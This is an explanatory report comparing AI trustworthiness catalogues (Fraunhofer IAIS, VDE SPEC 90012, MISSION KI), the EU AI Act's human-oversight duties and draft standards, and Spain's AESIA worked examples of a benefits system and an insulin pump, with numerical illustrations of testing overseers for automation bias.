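*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) is a specification for VDE, a German technology association that works on standards and product testing. The specification, VDE SPEC 90012, provides a way to describe a product and could form the basis for a trust label. It sets no minimum requirements and does not vary with the product's risk. Buyers can decide what level of trustworthiness to demand.

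"VCIO" stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value such as transparency is too abstract to measure, so the specification breaks it down into criteria. It then breaks each criterion into questions that serve as indicators, and each question into possible observations on a scale from A to G. One question is whether the developer has documented the origin of the data. The worst answer is no, and the best requires structured datasheets that record how the developer handled the data, who collected it and by what method.

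Hauschke and Hildebrandt adopt an earlier group's warning that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. Somebody has to decide at every level what counts as good evidence, so two careful groups could start with the same value and arrive at different questions.

The specification's five values are transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. "Responsible Human Oversight" is one of three criteria under accountability, along with life-cycle processes and corporate liability. A criterion on consent, information and influence for users and affected persons comes under privacy, and intelligibility comes under transparency. Agency, oversight and explainability therefore fall under three different values, which separates them more clearly than the Fraunhofer catalogue does. But a buyer who compared only the five overall grades would not see how a product did on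 oversight.

The specification's definitions help in judging when influence becomes undue. Hauschke and Hildebrandt define nudging as subtle steering that users do not notice but that leaves their options open. "Persuasive computing" goes further and is meant to prevent users from judging independently, for example by presenting the system's evaluation as if there were no alternative. The accept-all button in the hiring tool is somewhere between the two by these definitions, because recruiters can still remove a name but the screen's design discourages it.

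### The MISSION KI standard

The newest of the three catalogues is MISSION KI's voluntary quality standard, which draws on both earlier catalogues and on a German government catalogue for cloud services. MISSION KI was a federal initiative that the engineering academy acatech ran from May 2023 to December 2025 with 32 million euros from the federal digital ministry (VDE, 2025). VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) reports that the initiative's partners, including VDE, Fraunhofer IAIS, the consultancy PwC Germany and TÜV AI.Lab, presented the standard in Berlin on 26 November 2025. The standard is for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, and particularly for start-ups and smaller companies.

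OECD's *MISSION KI* page lists the standard's six values and their criteria. "Human supervision and control" has two criteria, human capacity to act and human supervision, so agency and oversight share a value but an assessor examines each one. Transparency covers traceability and documentation, explainability and interpretability, and external communication. The other four values are reliability, non-discrimination, AI-specific cybersecurity, and data quality, protection and management.

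| Catalogue | Human agency | Human oversight | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer IAIS, 2021 | Under autonomy and control | Under autonomy and control | Under transparency, with separate risk areas for experts and for users and affected persons |
| VDE SPEC 90012, 2022 | Partly under privacy, with consent, information and influence for users and affected persons | Under accountability | Under transparency, as intelligibility |
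| MISSION KI, 2025 | "Human capacity to act", under human supervision and control | "Human supervision", under the same value | Under transparency, beside traceability and external communication |

The headings do not fully separate the three requirements. VDE's *AI and Quality* (2026) describes human oversight and control as including people's ability to understand the system's decisions, freedom from manipulation, the choice of whether to use AI, and the power to intervene. A company could therefore need much the same evidence about explanations under two values.

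A company uses a protection needs analysis to decide which criteria apply and how strictly. For each criterion, it considers what harm could follow if the system did not work as intended, and typically rates the need for protection as high, moderate or low. Reliability always applies. The company may drop other values, wholly or partly, only under conditions defined in the analysis. The OECD gives the example of software that optimises power distribution. Non-discrimination matters little in this case because the decisions depend on technical parameters, but transparency matters a great deal because operators and regulators must be able to check why power went where it did.

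Assessors grade each observable from A, the strongest, to D, which fails the requirement. The rating also sets the target grade, and a high protection need requires an A. The OECD page describes the pass rule in two ways, once as a minimum for each criterion and once as a target for each value. If only the value had to reach its target, good results on capacity to act might make up for poor human supervision and control, depending on how the assessor combined the grades. A minimum for each criterion would prevent that.

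An early announcement on the German science news service idw promised a quality seal that would let people use AI applications with a feeling of safety. A pass now means only that the documented measures were found to suit the identified needs in a "plausibility check", which does not quantify the remaining risk. The auditor may be internal, and outside validation is optional.

### A maintenance tool as an example

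VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) sets out four steps: a use case description, a protection needs analysis, a quality assessment and a report. In an invented example, a small company sells software that reads vibration and temperature sensors on 200 pumps in a bottling plant and lists the pumps likely to fail within two weeks. A planner at the plant decides which pumps the technicians should open.

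The company first describes the tool's purpose, its connections to the sensors and its limits, such as training data from only two types of pump. It can probably leave non-discrimination out of the protection needs analysis, since the tool assesses machines. If the company later added a ranking of technicians by repair speed, it would have to include non-discrimination, and the product might no longer count as low-risk.

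The degree of human control also affects the rating. Suppose the company rates the need for human supervision as moderate because the planner approves every job. The plant then asks for a version that cancels routine inspections by itself when a pump looks healthy. A mistake in that version could go unnoticed until the pump broke, so the company rates the need as high and has to earn an A.

For the quality assessment, the company collects evidence for each audience. The tool shows the planner that a bearing's vibration has doubled since Monday, and the company's engineers check that this explanation reflects how the model works. The company also gives the plant a plain statement of how often the tool misses a failure. For capacity to act, the company shows that the planner can reject an alert without giving the software a reason. For supervision, it shows who looks for missed failures and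 who can restore the cancelled inspections.

Overreliance would be easy to miss. A planner who trusts the list may stop listening to a technician who says a pump sounds wrong. The company could test for this by planting ten errors in a month of old data and counting how many the planner notices. If the planner noticed only two, that would be a good reason to withhold the A, even if the manual was excellent.

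If supervision gets a B, the version that cancels inspections fails, and the report shows the company what to improve. A pass would apply only to the version the company assessed. It would lapse if the tool's purpose changed, the company significantly modified the software, or conditions changed materially, for example if the plant bought a new type of pump.

This product is easy to assess because it has one purpose and a narrow range of inputs. In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) apply the Fraunhofer method to products built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They consider it practically impossible to describe all the inputs such a model might receive, so developers compare models on benchmarks. They argue that assessors should still test the finished application against the requirements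 of its own use. They also warn that companies can build these applications so quickly that quality assurance may not keep up.

### What trial assessments found

Few trials have been published, and the OECD page lists no use cases for the MISSION KI standard. The Fraunhofer catalogue has at least one documented trial, on an art installation called RIOT. A viewer watches a film about a riot while a webcam records their face. Software classifies their expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the story changes to match.

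*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) rated autonomy and control as medium, because the film briefly influences viewers' perception, and transparency as low. To keep the trial manageable, the researchers then examined only reliability and fairness. The system fell short on both. It lacked complete documentation and robustness tests, and nobody had defined which groups it should treat fairly or how to measure fairness.

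Much of the difficulty came before any testing. The software no longer had active developers who could supply missing records, and Autischer and colleagues had to assume which model the installation used. The catalogue also requires a complete application in a real setting, so an assessor cannot test a model alone. They judged the catalogue good at structuring the work but cumbersome and time-consuming.

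The team later rebuilt the software so that they could correct its faults. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reports that they added data with the demographic information they needed, improved the model, and repeated the assessment. The new version met the criteria for reliability and fairness. They again left out the other medium-rated dimensions, now citing a lack of time, so neither trial shows how well the measures for autonomy and control work in practice. An assessor would have had to find out, for example, whether viewers knew that a camera was reading their faces and whether they could watch the film without it.

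The low rating for transparency was reasonable for an art installation, where an unexplained plot twist does little harm. Under the catalogue's rules, that rating ends the examination of transparency. But Autischer and colleagues classify facial emotion recognition as high-risk under the AI Act, which requires both transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems. A low rating in a voluntary catalogue does not exempt a provider from these requirements.

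## The EU AI Act and its draft standard on human oversight

The AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The provider must build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must appoint people able to do so. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses.

### Information, design and staffing

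Article 13 covers the information that a provider must give deployers. The system must be transparent enough for a deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions for use. The instructions give the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and its oversight measures. They have to describe features that help to explain an output only "where applicable", so Article 13 doesn't require every system to provide explanations. Affected persons have a separate right to an explanation under Article 86.

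Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The full text, *Article 14 Human Oversight*, lets the provider build oversight measures into the product where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider must identify the measures before the system goes on the market, and they must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

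Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. According to VDE, deployers must also follow the instructions for use, make sure that input data suit the system's purpose, and suspend use if a risk or malfunction arises.

All three articles apply to the software Gaube and colleagues describe, which marks suspected bleeding on a head CT scan and gives a probability for a radiologist to consider when making a diagnosis. Suppose the software often misses small bleeds close to the skull. Article 13 requires the provider to disclose this weakness, Article 14 requires that the radiologist have a way to correct the software's report, and Article 26 requires the hospital to choose someone who can recognise a small bleed and has the authority to make the correction.

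The hospital could do all this and still give each radiologist so many scans that nobody double-checks a negative result. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. Article 26 arguably rules out such targets by requiring "support" for overseers, since time is probably the support they need most, but it sets no minimum amount of time.

### The five abilities

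Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They fall into three groups:

- Knowledge: understanding the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies (point a), and interpreting its output correctly (point c).
- Awareness of bias: remaining aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output (point b).
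- Power to act: deciding not to use the system, or disregarding, overriding or reversing an output (point d), and intervening in the system or bringing it to a halt in a safe state (point e).

The two points on knowledge differ because someone can understand a system in general and still misread a particular output. Suppose the scan software detects 90 percent of bleeds and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of healthy scans. A radiologist might take an alarm to mean a 90 percent chance of bleeding. But if only 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, the software will flag 45 of those and 95 healthy ones, so fewer than a third of the alarms are real. A provider that states only the two rates describes the system accurately but does little to help the radiologist interpret a particular alarm.

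Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods" as an example of what can help overseers here. Explainability enters the oversight requirement mainly through this example, as an aid to the overseer. A different aid might work better. In the scan example, a note that about one alarm in three is real would probably be more useful than a heat map.

The point on bias is the least demanding of the five. On a narrow reading, a one-page warning in the training manual would satisfy it. Experiments can test whether such warnings change what people do.

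The Act goes further on the power to act than the AI HLEG's checklist, which covered stopping a system but had no question about overriding a single decision. Article 14 requires both. The Act also requires that the system stop in a safe state, which matters because an abrupt stop can itself do harm. If the scan software also sorts the queue of patients, for example, switching it off should leave the radiologists with a usable queue.

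Sterz and colleagues named four conditions for effective oversight. The five abilities cover two of them, causal power and knowledge, fairly well, but they address self-control only through awareness of one bias. None of the abilities concerns whether overseers want to intervene, and a provider could hardly ensure that they do. Their motivation depends mostly on the deployer, which decides how to treat an employee whose override turns out to be wrong.

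### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people at a distance by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters because independent review can reduce the number of false matches that both reviewers confirm. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five. If they judge independently, both will confirm about one false match in 25. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and always agrees with it, both will still confirm one in five.

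In Baum and Laux's terms, the reviewers are a gate, and confirming matches does not by itself count as overseeing the system. The overseer might be a supervisor who notices that the reviewers have stopped rejecting matches.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it counts as disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are probably among the main users of such systems, so the protection may be missing where a false match could lead to an arrest. The rest of Article 14 still applies in these areas.

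### Human agency without a duty of its own

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not include a separate duty on human agency. The term appears mainly in recital 27 of the preamble, where "human agency and oversight" means that AI should serve people as a tool, respect their dignity and personal autonomy, and work in a way that people can control. A recital can help a court interpret the law, but it does not itself create a duty.

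Some binding provisions protect parts of agency. Article 26 requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as a hiring tool, makes or helps make decisions about them. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Outside the rules for high-risk systems, Article 5 bans certain kinds of manipulation and Article 50 requires chatbots to be recognisable as machines.

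Article 14 also protects the overseers' own judgement, but only to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The third hiring tool's accept-all button led recruiters to stop using their power to override. An authority could challenge that design on the ground that nobody can oversee the tool effectively. It would find it harder to challenge exam-scoring software that gradually makes teachers doubt their own marking while a well-trained colleague oversees it, because the oversight works even though the teachers may have lost some agency.

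The Act's only general duty on AI knowledge became weaker in July 2026. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to support its development, and they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. This probably changes little for overseers of high-risk systems, because Article 26 separately requires them to have the necessary competence and training.

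### When the duties start to apply

Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems and set two dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
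| Products under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union attributed the delay partly to the late arrival of standards and guidance and the late appointment of national authorities. It left the wording of the three articles unchanged, but for products such as medical devices, it allowed the Commission to limit particular requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where existing product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. This power does not cover Article 26, so a hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers even if the Commission relaxed the manufacturer's duties.

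Most of the Act will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

A grace period extends the delay for some systems. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant date, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore lack a proper override function for years. The exemption also gives providers a reason to put off improvements that would count as significant changes, though few makers of AI software can leave a product unchanged for long.

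### One draft standard becomes three

Article 14 does not specify how quickly an overseer must be able to act or how a provider should test for automation bias. Harmonised standards are meant to supply such detail. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to show that the system does not comply. Before citing a standard, the Commission checks whether it reflects the law accurately.

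Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting the standard on oversight through a joint committee, JTC 21. They first planned to cover three subjects in one document. In December 2025, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, still referred to a single draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, on "Logging, Transparency and Human Oversight". The three subjects were still combined in February 2026, when the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the working group had sent the final version of the text to the Commission.

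The committee then divided the text, apparently in stages. On 11 March 2026 the Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026), registered a part 3 that covered transparency and human oversight together. By May, logging had a draft to itself, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Luxembourg's list of standards, Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, now has three separate parts under development:

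- part 1, on logging
- part 2, on transparency
- part 3, on human oversight

This arrangement matches the Act, which has one article for each subject, and should make gaps easier to see. For example, a provider that followed only part 3 would gain no presumption that its instructions for deployers are adequate. The subjects still overlap. Part 1 has a heading for events that help deployers monitor a system in operation, and overseers who review past decisions will depend on records of those events. Part 3 has headings on interpreting outputs, which is close to explainability.

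The drafting is late. In October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two organisations asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026. Part 3 was not published until 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October, according to the German standards body DIN's entry *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). That left less than three months to deal with the comments and finish the text before the end of the year.

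The draft may still change a good deal. A related draft on quality management failed to get enough votes at the same stage in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. It was still published, according to the Luxembourg list.

### What the draft on human oversight covers

DIN sells the full draft of part 3, from 105.20 euros, and publishes the contents list for free as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not how strict its requirements are, so the examples below illustrate the headings and do not come from the draft.

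The draft ties oversight to risk management. It begins with identifying risk scenarios and then turns to the "reaction timeframe", presumably the time available for a person to prevent the harm. For example, an operator overseeing software that controls chemical dosing at a waterworks might need 90 seconds to respond to an alarm: 20 to notice it, 40 to understand it and 30 to close the valve. If the water becomes unsafe after 60 seconds, the operator cannot prevent the harm, however well trained or attentive. The draft has a heading for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. At the waterworks, one solution would be an automatic limit on the dose, which people set in advance and check later.

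Another heading is "overload and conflict". An overseer who can handle any one of ten alarms may fail when all ten sound at once, and two overseers may give the system contradictory instructions.

The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories:

- Retrospective review: someone examines outputs after the event. A senior radiologist might re-read a sample of last week's scans.
- Alert-triggered intervention: the system or a monitoring tool calls for attention. The scan software might warn that an image is too blurred to analyse.
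- Continuous monitoring: someone watches the system throughout its operation, as the operator at the waterworks might.

The right choice depends largely on how quickly the overseer must react, since a review comes too late to help a patient whose scan result was wrong. Alerts are faster and spare the overseer hours of watching, but they only work for problems that the system or monitoring tool can detect, so a confident wrong answer may not trigger one. Continuous monitoring could catch some of those errors, but Gaube and colleagues point out that humans are poorly suited to long periods of passive watching. For many systems a combination seems sensible, with alerts for urgent problems and reviews for the errors that alerts miss.

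The draft standard has two sections on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. The testing section may go further than Article 14(4), where point (b) only concerns awareness. That depends largely on what the provider has to test, since a quiz about automation bias would measure knowledge, while a trial that included wrong outputs would measure behaviour. The two sections together take up less than a page of the roughly 29-page draft, so the committee has probably left the choice of method largely to the provider.

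The draft has separate headings for four functions that an overseer can use to intervene. Article 14 names all four without defining them, and the differences matter in practice:

- Disregard: the overseer leaves the output out of the decision. A recruiter reads an application without considering its rating.
- Override: the overseer replaces the output. The recruiter moves a rejected applicant onto the shortlist.
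- Reverse: the overseer undoes something that has already happened. The employer withdraws a rejection letter and offers the interview after all.
- Safe state transition: the overseer brings the system to a condition in which it can do no further harm. The tool stops sending letters, and applications wait for a person to read them.

Reversal is often the hardest to provide. An employer that withdraws a rejection letter still cannot give back a place that someone else has filled. Software that acts on its outputs immediately may need a delay before each action so that a person can reverse the output before it takes effect.

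The following table sets the five abilities beside the headings that seem closest to them.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Group | Nearest headings in part 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Knowledge | Training material; the three categories of measures |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Awareness of bias | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias |
| Interpret the output | Knowledge | Output interpretation support |
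| Not use, disregard, override or reverse | Power to act | Disregard; override; reverse |
| Intervene or stop safely | Power to act | Safe state transition |

Remote biometric identification has its own group of headings, which include technical means of preventing the use of unreviewed identifications, the independence of the reviewers, and their competence. The calculation about false matches depends on the reviewers' independence, which a provider can support by hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second. Part 1 adds a heading on recording who took part in a review.

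BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's page on part 3, describes the draft as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so deployers are not its main audience. The draft does cover measures that deployers carry out, including limits on how much risk may remain when a provider relies on those measures. Such limits would discourage providers from skipping an expensive safeguard and writing in the manual that the customer should have someone watch the system. The draft seems to offer less help with the deployer's decisions about whom to appoint, how many hours they should work and how to treat people who override the system.

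### The international draft

Deployers may find more that applies to them in ISO/IEC 42105, a draft from the two main international standards organisations. The draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers all types of organisation and the whole life of a system, from development to retirement. It defines human oversight as human control and monitoring of AI systems, and it extends an earlier specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200. A twelve-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025, and German experts could comment on it until 16 February 2026.

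ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance, whereas part 3 of the European draft also contains requirements that an assessor can check a system against. Following ISO/IEC 42105 would give a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the European bodies adopted it and the European Commission cited it. The Commission prefers to build on international standards where it can. However, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI, did not fit the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission requested a new European standard. A company that sells worldwide might reasonably use ISO/IEC 42105 to organise its oversight and the European standard to demonstrate compliance.

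### Documents or measured performance

None of these texts settles how an authority should decide whether human oversight is effective. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe possible methods ranging from checklists to experiments.

An auditor using a checklist confirms that the overseers have been trained and told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. This is cheap, and companies already know how to do it. Langer and colleagues object that an organisation can tick every item while its overseers miss most errors. A longer list would not solve the problem, because one could keep adding requirements about overseers' skills, shift lengths and working conditions indefinitely.

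In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, for example by giving different groups different kinds of explanation. Experiments produce evidence about how effective the oversight is, but they require expertise that many companies lack. The results may not carry over from one hospital to another, and a software update or a change of staff may make them outdated.

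Testing human oversight takes work, partly because a precise estimate requires many planted errors. Suppose a hospital hides 20 wrong results among several hundred scans and its radiologists catch 16 of them. The detection rate is 80 percent, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be between 58 and 92 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). With 200 hidden errors and 160 catches, the range narrows to between 74 and 85 percent, but someone has to prepare ten times as many errors. The hospital also has to count the correct results that the radiologists overrule, since a radiologist who rejected everything would catch every error.

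The wording of Article 14 gives some support to each approach. The first paragraph requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which suggests a measurable result. The fourth requires only that the provider enable overseers to do certain things, which the provider can largely prove with documents. A provider might fairly object to being held responsible when a hospital has exhausted staff oversee a system through a well-designed interface.

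Langer and colleagues favour a combination, such as a checklist first and an experiment where the answers are unclear. It might be better to choose the type of evidence according to the ability being assessed. An assessor can confirm that an override function exists by using it, and can check overseers' knowledge by asking them what an output means. For automation bias, documents are weak evidence, because overseers may wrongly believe that they check every result. If experiments are too expensive to require everywhere, they should be used to test for automation bias.

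Even with unlimited resources, researchers could not always establish which outputs an overseer should have rejected, because a system cannot satisfy all of the several definitions of fairness at once. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement after the event as the best one possible. Small companies may avoid AI altogether if they cannot tell what the law requires.

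### The Dagstuhl framework

The framework of Gaube and colleagues came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently mitigate risks when an AI system is used for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. They measure the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

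That is a stricter measure than the number of errors caught. Suppose the scan software would cause serious harm to 10 patients in every 10,000 if nobody intervened. The radiologists prevent six of these cases but harm two other patients by overruling correct results. They have caught 60 percent of the harmful errors, but the number of harmed patients has fallen by only 40 percent, from ten to six. Serious harm is also rare, so a single hospital might need years of records to detect the difference. Most organisations will have to measure error detection and argue that harm falls with it.

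The framework separates the work itself, which Gaube and colleagues call the task layer, from the oversight of that work. Overseers follow a loop in which they monitor the task, assess the risk, decide, intervene if necessary and then monitor the effect. To monitor, they must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be able to act, and a suitable action must be feasible at that moment. Checking these conditions helps identify where the loop breaks. If radiologists miss a warning because it appears in a corner of the screen, more training on the software's limitations will probably not help.

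The framework's three layers of oversight work the same way in a hospital as in the hiring example. A radiologist corrects the report on one patient in real time. At the systemic layer, a developer who finds that accuracy has declined across many patients may retrain the software. At the compliance layer, an officer may use patient reports to demand retraining.

These layers describe what a person overseeing the system is responsible for, while the draft standard's three categories of measures describe when and why someone looks at the system, so the two do not correspond one to one. An alert can go to a radiologist about one blurred image or to a developer about a month of declining accuracy. A retrospective review may lead to retraining or to a complaint against the provider. An organisation could therefore have all three kinds of measure but nobody with the authority to demand a repair.

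Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for documenting who monitors what, with which tools and with what power to intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The trials tested whether people could use the template, not whether oversight reduced harm. So although the framework defines effectiveness by results, its main tool for now produces only documents. Preparing them can still expose faults. In the hiring case, it revealed that two formally designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Any two people who have to confirm the same biometric match face the same risk.

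## Spain's worked examples of a benefits system and an insulin pump

Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA) has worked out how the AI Act's duties might apply to two invented systems, one that grants social aid to families and one that doses insulin. AESIA (2025) describes both in an introductory guide and covers human oversight and transparency in separate guides.

The guides came from a Spanish "sandbox", a pilot scheme in which companies practise the Act's conformity assessment with official help. The organisers chose 12 high-risk systems from 41 proposals. The 10 December 2025 version of the guides is not binding, and the agency planned to update the guides once the EU had amended the Act. The agency presents the examples as teaching aids, not as specifications for a real system.

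### How much the systems decide

The aid system collects data on a family, predicts its short-term risk of social exclusion, and determines whether the family qualifies for aid and in what range. The criteria include income over a period, the number and ages of family members, recurring costs such as a mortgage, and any disability. The insulin pump records blood sugar, activity, pulse and blood oxygen, predicts a trend, and delivers insulin. It also sends alarms to the patient and the doctor.

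The guides differ in how much they involve people. In AESIA's introductory guide, the aid system "directly" determines access and amount, and the pump delivers insulin automatically. In the oversight guide (AESIA, 2025), an official validates each family's amount, and a doctor validates or adjusts each dose before the patient refills the pump and administers the insulin.

An aid office could work this way, since a family can usually wait a few days for a careful decision. Whether the pump could depends on how often the dose changes. A doctor could approve one dose a day, but a pump that adjusted the insulin every five minutes would need 288 approvals per patient per day. The review in the oversight guide therefore suits a device that proposes doses infrequently, but hardly fits the automatic pump in the introductory guide.

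Adding a human decision would probably not take the aid system out of the high-risk category. As an example of a high-risk system, the European Commission cites one that assesses unemployment benefit claims and makes a recommendation.

### What each audience has to know

In the transparency guide, AESIA (2025) names three audiences for each system:

| Audience | Aid system | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
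| Professionals | Granting officials: whether the system follows aid policy, how accurate its predictions are, whether similar families get similar results, and the details of each decision | Physicians: whether the doses have the right medical effect and reach the desired accuracy |
| Technicians | The same information in technical terms | The same information in technical terms |
| Affected persons | Applicant families: why they received this amount and not another, or why the office refused them and what would change the result | Patients: what doses they are receiving, what effect these have, and why a dose has changed |

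The agency wants officials to know how accurately the system predicts social exclusion, but this is hard to measure. If a family receives aid and avoids exclusion, nobody can easily tell whether the prediction was wrong or the aid worked. An office would also need to follow up the families it refused, but those families would still differ from the ones that received aid.

For families and patients, AESIA refers to a right to know which criteria and information led to a decision, and what would have changed it. It gives a brief "NO" as its example of an unacceptable answer. This goes further than the text of Article 13, which is about informing deployers. A provider that followed the guide would build in explanations for families from the start instead of leaving the aid office to write them afterwards.

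### Three ways to explain a decision

The first of the guide's three explanation measures is to move from the global to the particular. Officials should be able to see the general criteria, then the decisions on a group of similar families, and then the decision on one family. The middle level lets them check consistency. If the system offers one family 300 euros a month and nine similar families about 500, an official has a reason to investigate.

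Consistency can also hide a fault. If a system underestimated the needs of all single parents in the same way, an official who compared them only with one another would not notice. AESIA recognises that historical data mostly describe traditional families and asks for equal treatment of newer family structures. Testing for equal treatment would mean comparing single parents with couples who have similar incomes and costs.

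The second measure is to adapt the language to each audience. The provider builds the screens, and the deployer uses them to inform its staff and the people affected. Officials and physicians may get dashboards with statistics, while patients should get the kind of explanation a doctor would give at a check-up.

The third measure is the counterfactual, which the guide also uses to cover why the system produced one result and not another. In its example, a family that was refused aid learns online that it would have received the aid if its application had included a dependent relative. The system had detected the relative, but the family had not provided the data. The family can now correct the application, but it might reasonably ask why an official who could see the same discrepancy did not contact it before refusing.

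Other counterfactuals would be true but useless. A family that learns it would have qualified with 60 euros less income a month can hardly act on that, except by working less. The guide has no counterfactual for the pump, though one could be valuable. A patient who learned that the dose would have been two units lower if the pump had recorded a 40-minute run might notice that it had missed that morning's run. The explanation would need careful wording so that nobody took it as advice to go running after the full dose.

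AESIA also limits what an explanation may reveal. A refusal should not include detailed finances for the whole family, because some of that information may be private to one member. Suppose an adult son had savings his family didn't know about, and these caused the refusal. The office could tell his mother that the household's total resources were too high and let each member check their own data, but she would not learn that his savings were the reason.

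For both systems, the agency chooses decision trees and linear regressions, which people can interpret directly, and rules out neural networks. It reasons that a gain in accuracy might not matter much when predicting something as uncertain as social exclusion. That seems fair for the aid system, but the reasoning does not apply to the pump, where slightly better predictions might prevent dangerously low blood sugar. The provider would have to measure the difference before giving up the more accurate model.

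### The oversight measures

Overseers work through a human-machine interface, which the provider supplies and the deployer uses to monitor the system. AESIA notes that these interfaces are often at an early stage of development for AI, and it wants people without technical training to be able to use them also.

The guide's "governance model" sets out who does what throughout the system's life, and it involves managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors. For the pump, the hospital needs procedures for monitoring patients' readings, handling alarms and validating doses. Medical and technical staff receive training and are then assessed on it, and patients learn how to administer the dose. The agency asks for particular attention when a new version arrives, for example one that covers patients with additional illnesses.

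The deployer also chooses between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. AESIA chooses a human in the loop for both examples, and generally recommends it for high-risk systems because a correction after the system has acted may not undo the harm. AESIA wants a human in command in either case.

Both arrangements need a way to switch the system off immediately and a plan for continuing the service without it. The plan matters especially for the pump, because the patient still needs insulin after the software stops. One solution would be a fixed dosing schedule that the doctor sets in advance.

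The system must also record what it proposed or did and what the responsible person finally decided. A hospital could use these records to see how often each doctor changes a dose, and whether that rate has fallen over time.

### Testing people with deliberate errors

To counter automation bias, AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, which produces some wrong outputs to find out whether users notice them. The provider builds the function, and the deployer uses it in pre-release tests and in training. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official has to spot the error, mark it and enter the correct range. In the pump example, a doctor does the same with an unsuitable dose for a patient with abnormal blood values.

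Officials who fail such a test by approving plainly wrong amounts during a training session, when they have every reason to be alert, are unlikely to do better on a busy workday.

A good result is weaker evidence. Suppose one output in ten is wrong during the session, but only one in 200 in normal work. An official who decides 40 cases a day would then see about one error a week, among many correct outputs that could be approved quickly without harm. The session also provides little evidence of how the same official will behave after a year with the system.

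An official may fail because they deferred to the system or because they don't know the rules. To separate these causes, the office could give the same 20 cases to a comparable group without the system's proposals. If that group gets 17 right on average, while officials who see the wrong proposals get 11 right, the gap of six is a rough estimate of the proposals' effect. The three cases that the unaided group gets wrong suggest gaps in knowledge or unclear rules.

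The choice of errors also matters. Both of the guide's examples contain mistakes that a careful person can find in the data on the screen. But AESIA introduces the need for oversight with a different failure, in which a physical fault in the device gives false blood readings and the system proposes a wrong dose. That dose might look sensible given those readings. The doctor would need an independent blood test or a conversation with the patient to catch the error, so a hospital should test whether doctors seek either when something seems odd. An aid office should also plant some wrongful refusals, since the guide's example only tests a wrong amount.

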